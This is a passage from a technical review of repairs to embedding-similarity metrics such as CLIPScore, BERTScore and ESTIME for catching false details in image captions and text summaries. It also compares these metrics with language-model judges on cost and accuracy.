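Some of the gain may come from a preference for captions with fewer nouns. If the photo did show a car and "car" got 0.50, the longer caption would be true, but its F-CLIPScore would be 0.61, still below 0.63. Most of the false captions in OHD-Caps add objects, so penalizing every extra noun would help there even if the noun scores carried no information. The formula also can't help much when the colors in "the black jacket and the blue sky" are swapped, because both versions contain the same nouns.

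Oh and Hwang also used F-CLIPScore to filter the training data of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They tested the model on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects an image contains. Without filtering, the model was right 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. Removing the 30% of image-text pairs with the lowest F-CLIPScores raised this to 55.5%, but removing 20%, 40%, 50% or 60% gave between 50.1% and 51.8%, so the improvement may be luck. They also ran only the first stage of LLaVA's training, so a fully trained model might not benefit.

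In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) also cut the image into many overlapping crops. They split the caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog", and include the full caption as another phrase. For each phrase, they take the highest cosine similarity with any crop, then average these values to get the score. This is BERTScore's precision with phrases and crops instead of tokens. If the image shows a white cat and a black dog, no crop matches "black cat" well.

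They tested this on pairs of computer-generated scenes that differ in one swapped property, each with its own caption. A model passes only if it finds the right caption for both images and the right image for both captions. Four random numbers would pass one time in six, or 17%. These are the percentages passed:

| Model | Color | Size | Material | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
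| CLIP with crops and phrases | 76.5 | 4.7 | 15.7 | 2.5 |
| Largest SigLIP 2 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Largest SigLIP 2 with crops and phrases | 96.2 | 18.1 | 91.7 | 19.7 |

The encoders are unchanged, so they must already contain the color information that the single cosine doesn't capture. This weakens the case that CLIP's training is the whole problem. Size and quantity remain close to or below 17%, probably because cropping to one object removes the others it should be compared with. Relations would be difficult too, because "a cat chasing a dog" and "a dog chasing a cat" contain the same two animals, and only the full caption distinguishes them.

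### Counting mismatches instead of averaging

Averaging lets a long summary hide a wrong word. Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), in *Estimation of Summary-to-Text Inconsistency by Mismatched Embeddings*, count suspicious words instead. Their metric, ESTIME, works in three steps:

1. It hides words in the article and the summary, a few at a time, and has BERT produce an embedding for each hidden word from its context.
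2. For each summary word that also occurs somewhere in the article, it finds the most similar of the article's embeddings.
3. If the two hidden words are different, it adds one to the count of possible errors.

Suppose an article says that a drug "reduced deaths by 12 percent" in a trial at 21 hospitals, and the summary says "reduced deaths by 21 percent". ESTIME uses embedding similarity only to find the word in the article whose context best matches that of "21" in the summary. That word is "12", and ESTIME counts an error because it requires an exact match. BERTScore gives partial credit because "12" and "21" have similar embeddings.

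On the SummEval summaries, ESTIME's rank correlation with experts' consistency ratings was 0.37, compared with 0.11 for BERTScore F1. Part of the gap arises because ESTIME compared each summary with the article, while BERTScore compared it with references. SUPERT, another similarity metric that doesn't use human references, reached 0.30.

Requiring an exact match also favors copying, and these machine summaries copy a lot. Vasilyev and Bohannon therefore tried human summaries, which use more varied wording, and replaced three words in half of them with plausible alternatives. ESTIME's correlation with the presence of errors was only 0.17. That corresponds to a ROC AUC of about 60%, so ESTIME would rate a damaged summary above an intact one about 40% of the time. The other metrics they tested did worse.

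### Finding the word that doesn't fit the image

A low CLIPScore doesn't show which part of a caption is wrong. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (Nam, Im and colleagues, 2025) traces the score back to single words. CLIP's text encoder has attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the caption's vector. The method calculates how the similarity would change if each weight rose slightly, then multiplies that change by the weight. A clearly negative result for "snowboard" means that the word lowers the caption's similarity to the image, so the method flags it.

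On FOIL, where each caption has one wrong noun, the method correctly identified that noun 73% of the time with the version of CLIP that CLIPScore uses, and 84% of the time with a larger version. It did much worse on HAT, which has 400 captions written by captioning models and checked by people, where the larger version's top choice was a real error only 35% of the time.

Nam and colleagues also combine the negative words into a score for the whole caption, called F-CLIPScore, which is unrelated to Oh and Hwang's metric of the same name. On HAT, it was slightly worse than plain CLIPScore at ranking captions with errors above captions without them (an average precision of 0.36 against 0.39). A repair that works on inserted errors can therefore make a score less useful on natural ones.

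The method is also weak on the same details as CLIP. On another dataset, which pairs prompts with generated images, it found 34% of the nouns that didn't fit the image, but only 13% of the prepositions and 8% of the numbers.

### Training on false statements

The remaining repairs change the embeddings themselves. Anschütz and colleagues collected about 69,000 sentence pairs, half of them paraphrases and half negations or similar contradictions. They used these to train NegMPNet, a version of the sentence-embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2. The table shows how strongly the cosine reacts to different changes, on the scale where replacing a translation with an unrelated one gives about 1:

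| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negated | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Number replaced | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Gender changed | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Name replaced | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The gain on negation extends to opposites, though the training data contained some opposites too. It doesn't extend to numbers, and the model became less sensitive to wrong names.

NegMPNet also got worse at finding relevant documents. Its average score on 20 search tasks fell from 43.1 to 36.1. On ArguAna, where the task is to find a counterargument, its score fell from 46.5 to 19.5, which makes sense because a model that pushes contradictions apart will have trouble finding texts that disagree. An embedding that is good for search may have to keep a statement and its denial close together, while fact-checking requires them to be far apart.

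Anschütz and colleagues trained a second metric, NegBLEURT, on the same pairs plus human-rated translations. Its reaction to negation was 0.93, but fell to 0.35 when they left out the largest source of contradictions, Wikipedia claims and their refutations.

In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) trained CLIP on pieces of captions. The resulting model, CS-CLIP, is trained to give "brown horse" a higher similarity than "white horse" to a photo of a brown horse near a barn, and "horse near barn" a higher similarity than "horse inside barn". When in use, it still compares one image vector with one caption vector.

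The test adds a single false detail to a short, correct description. The score should fall, and guessing would be right half the time. Kargi and colleagues also tried several other kinds of training:

| Training | False object added | False relation added |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 40.2% | 27.8% |
| Captions with swapped words (NegCLIP) | 62.2% | 45.5% |
| Captions with false objects | 71.7% | 36.5% |
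| Captions with false objects and relations | 66.5% | 82.7% |
| CS-CLIP | 73.6% | 79.2% |

The model trained on false objects did worse than guessing on false relations. Models improved greatly on relations only when their training included false relations.

Even CS-CLIP's gains depend partly on which language model wrote the errors. Its overall accuracy was 76.4% when the same model wrote the false details for training and testing, but 67.2% when a different model wrote those for testing. On 16 existing benchmarks, average accuracy at choosing captions rose from 52.0% to 57.8%. In 58% of cases, CS-CLIP ranked a true addition above the short description and a false one below it, so the improvement doesn't come just from preferring short captions.

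### Do the gains carry over to other errors?

The generated scenes that Miranda and colleagues used are a severe test of this because they look unlike the training photographs. NegCLIP scored 83.6% on SugarCrepe, up from 73.0% for the original CLIP, but it passed only 1.8% of the generated scenes, compared with 1.4% for the original. Four other CLIP variants trained to detect such details passed between 1.2% and 1.7%.

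Repairs for negation show the same pattern. According to *Not Just What's There*, a version of CLIP called CoN-CLIP scored 99.7% on validation examples from the collection it had trained on, but fell well behind a rival method on other data. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that CLIP versions trained on negation often retrieved images containing the excluded object when the combination of objects was unfamiliar. Shifting the embeddings at the time of use, without retraining, worked better, putting a correct image first in 80% of searches.

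The gains are narrow partly because the training errors resemble the test errors. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that many methods train on false colors and positions, the same kinds of errors that SugarCrepe tests. This helps explain why they do worse on SugarCrepe++, which includes reworded true captions. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) found that CLIP models trained on false captions became oversensitive to changes and gave lower scores to rewordings that were still true. Training on true rewordings as well reduced the problem, but the models still performed far worse than people.

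Retraining also reduces CLIP's general ability. In *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025), all seven retrained models did worse on average than the original CLIP across 23 image-classification datasets. This loss matters because recognizing what is in a picture is the part of caption checking that CLIP already does well.

### When does a repaired score become a different kind of checker?

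A similarity score computes a vector for each item separately and then compares the vectors, which reduces computation. For a summary of 3 sentences and an article of 30, SBERTScore processes 33 sentences, while SummaC processes 90 pairs. The article's vectors can also be reused for every later summary. But the information that a sentence's vector retains can't depend on the claim that the sentence will be used to check.

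By this definition, SBERTScore, Oh and Hwang's F-CLIPScore and CS-CLIP are still similarity scores. ESTIME is a hybrid because its final step is an exact comparison of words. NegBLEURT and the Sinhala detector are trained graders that process both texts together. The Sinhala detector shares little with BERTScore beyond the type of network.

Miranda and colleagues left CLIP's encoders unchanged and added a small network that processes all the pieces of the image and caption together. This raised CLIP's result on the generated scenes from 1.4% to between 13% and 15%, depending on the training data. When the same network received only the two finished vectors, the result was 1.2%. The improvement therefore came from access to the pieces, and a larger network on top of the usual embeddings would probably not have helped.

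### Cost and accuracy beside language-model judges

Language-model judges are the main alternative for text. In the test by Valjakka and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 mislabelled fewer than half as many answers as BERTScore. That test used plain BERTScore, and Ye and colleagues compared SBERTScore with older checkers, so neither study compares a repaired score with a current judge. SBERTScore's two-point lead over BERTScore on the combined summaries gives little reason to expect it to close the gap between BERTScore and Claude.

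LLM judges make different kinds of errors than similarity scores do. Many come from the instructions, as when a strict prompt led GPT-5.4 to reject nearly every correct answer from one model. Similarity scores avoid this problem because they take no instructions, but this also means they can't be instructed to treat a harmless extra detail differently from a false one. Judges also miss hallucinations, as GPT-4o-mini did in Sinha's test.

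For images, the closest equivalent is a question to a vision-language model. VQAScore, a metric from 2024, asks whether the image shows what the caption describes and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the score:

VQAScore = P("yes" | image, "Does this figure show [caption]?")

The model processes the image and the caption together, so it can in principle check who is chasing whom. But the result is reliable only if the model answers accurately, and the partly trained LLaVA in Oh and Hwang's experiment did no better than chance on simple yes-or-no questions about objects. A single probability for a long caption also doesn't show which detail is wrong.

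Nam and colleagues measured what such models cost when asked to name the part of a caption that doesn't fit. An entailment model graded each reply against a human label, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Images per second | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Word tracing, small CLIP | 7.9 | 0.61 |
| Word tracing, large CLIP | 5.8 | 0.66 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
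| PaLI 17B, trained for this task | not reported | 0.79 |

Checking 1,000 images would take about two minutes with the small CLIP and an hour with MiniGPT-v2. CLIP also scored higher than the models not trained for the task, partly because those models gave long, unstructured replies that were hard to grade. In one case, the caption wrongly mentioned a cell phone, and MiniGPT-v2's objection was that the doll holding it was not a stuffed animal. These models date from 2023 and current ones are far more capable, so the accuracy results are more outdated than the speed difference.

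Researchers who need reliable labels still don't leave the final decision to models. To build their test of false details, Kargi and colleagues screened candidate details with Qwen3-VL-30B, a vision-language model from Alibaba, and had Claude Opus 5 review them and suggest replacements. They then checked every remaining candidate against its image themselves and threw out any that were true or ambiguous.
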